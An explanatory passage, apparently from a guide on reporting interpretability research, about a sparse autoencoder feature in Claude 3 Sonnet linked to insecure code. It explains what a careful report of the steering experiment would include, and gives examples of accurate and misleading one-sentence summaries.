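| What was not tested? | No published results on removing the feature, steering within its natural range, comparison with random features, or later versions of the model |
| Who could use the finding? | A developer could test the feature as a warning sign for insecure code, but the paper does not show that it works as one |

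The form should include the number of features searched, because a surprising match means less after a long search. Someone who looks through a million features for one that sounds dangerous will almost certainly find one. The same match would mean more if the researchers had chosen the feature in advance.

For a similar reason, a report of the causal evidence needs to include the steering strength. The buffer overflow was a real mistake because the program set aside one byte too few for the text it was copying. But the feature never reached that strength in the activity the researchers observed, so the experiment does not explain any insecure code the model may write in ordinary use.

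The row on what was not tested should also include the text used to train the SAE. Templeton and colleagues did not use any of the conversations that Anthropic uses to train Claude to act as an assistant. Features found this way can still be active in conversations, but their example texts show little about how often they are active there or what they do.

A good one-sentence summary would be: "Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on insecure code, and forcing it far above its normal range made the model write a security flaw, but the feature's effect in ordinary use is unknown."

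"Scientists have found the part of Claude that makes it write dangerous code" would be a bad description of the finding. "The part" implies that there is only one, which nobody has shown, and "makes it" implies that the feature ordinarily causes such code, when the evidence comes from an extreme experiment. "The feature only recognises insecure code, so it is harmless" would be just as bad, because the steering experiment showed that the feature can do more than recognise it.
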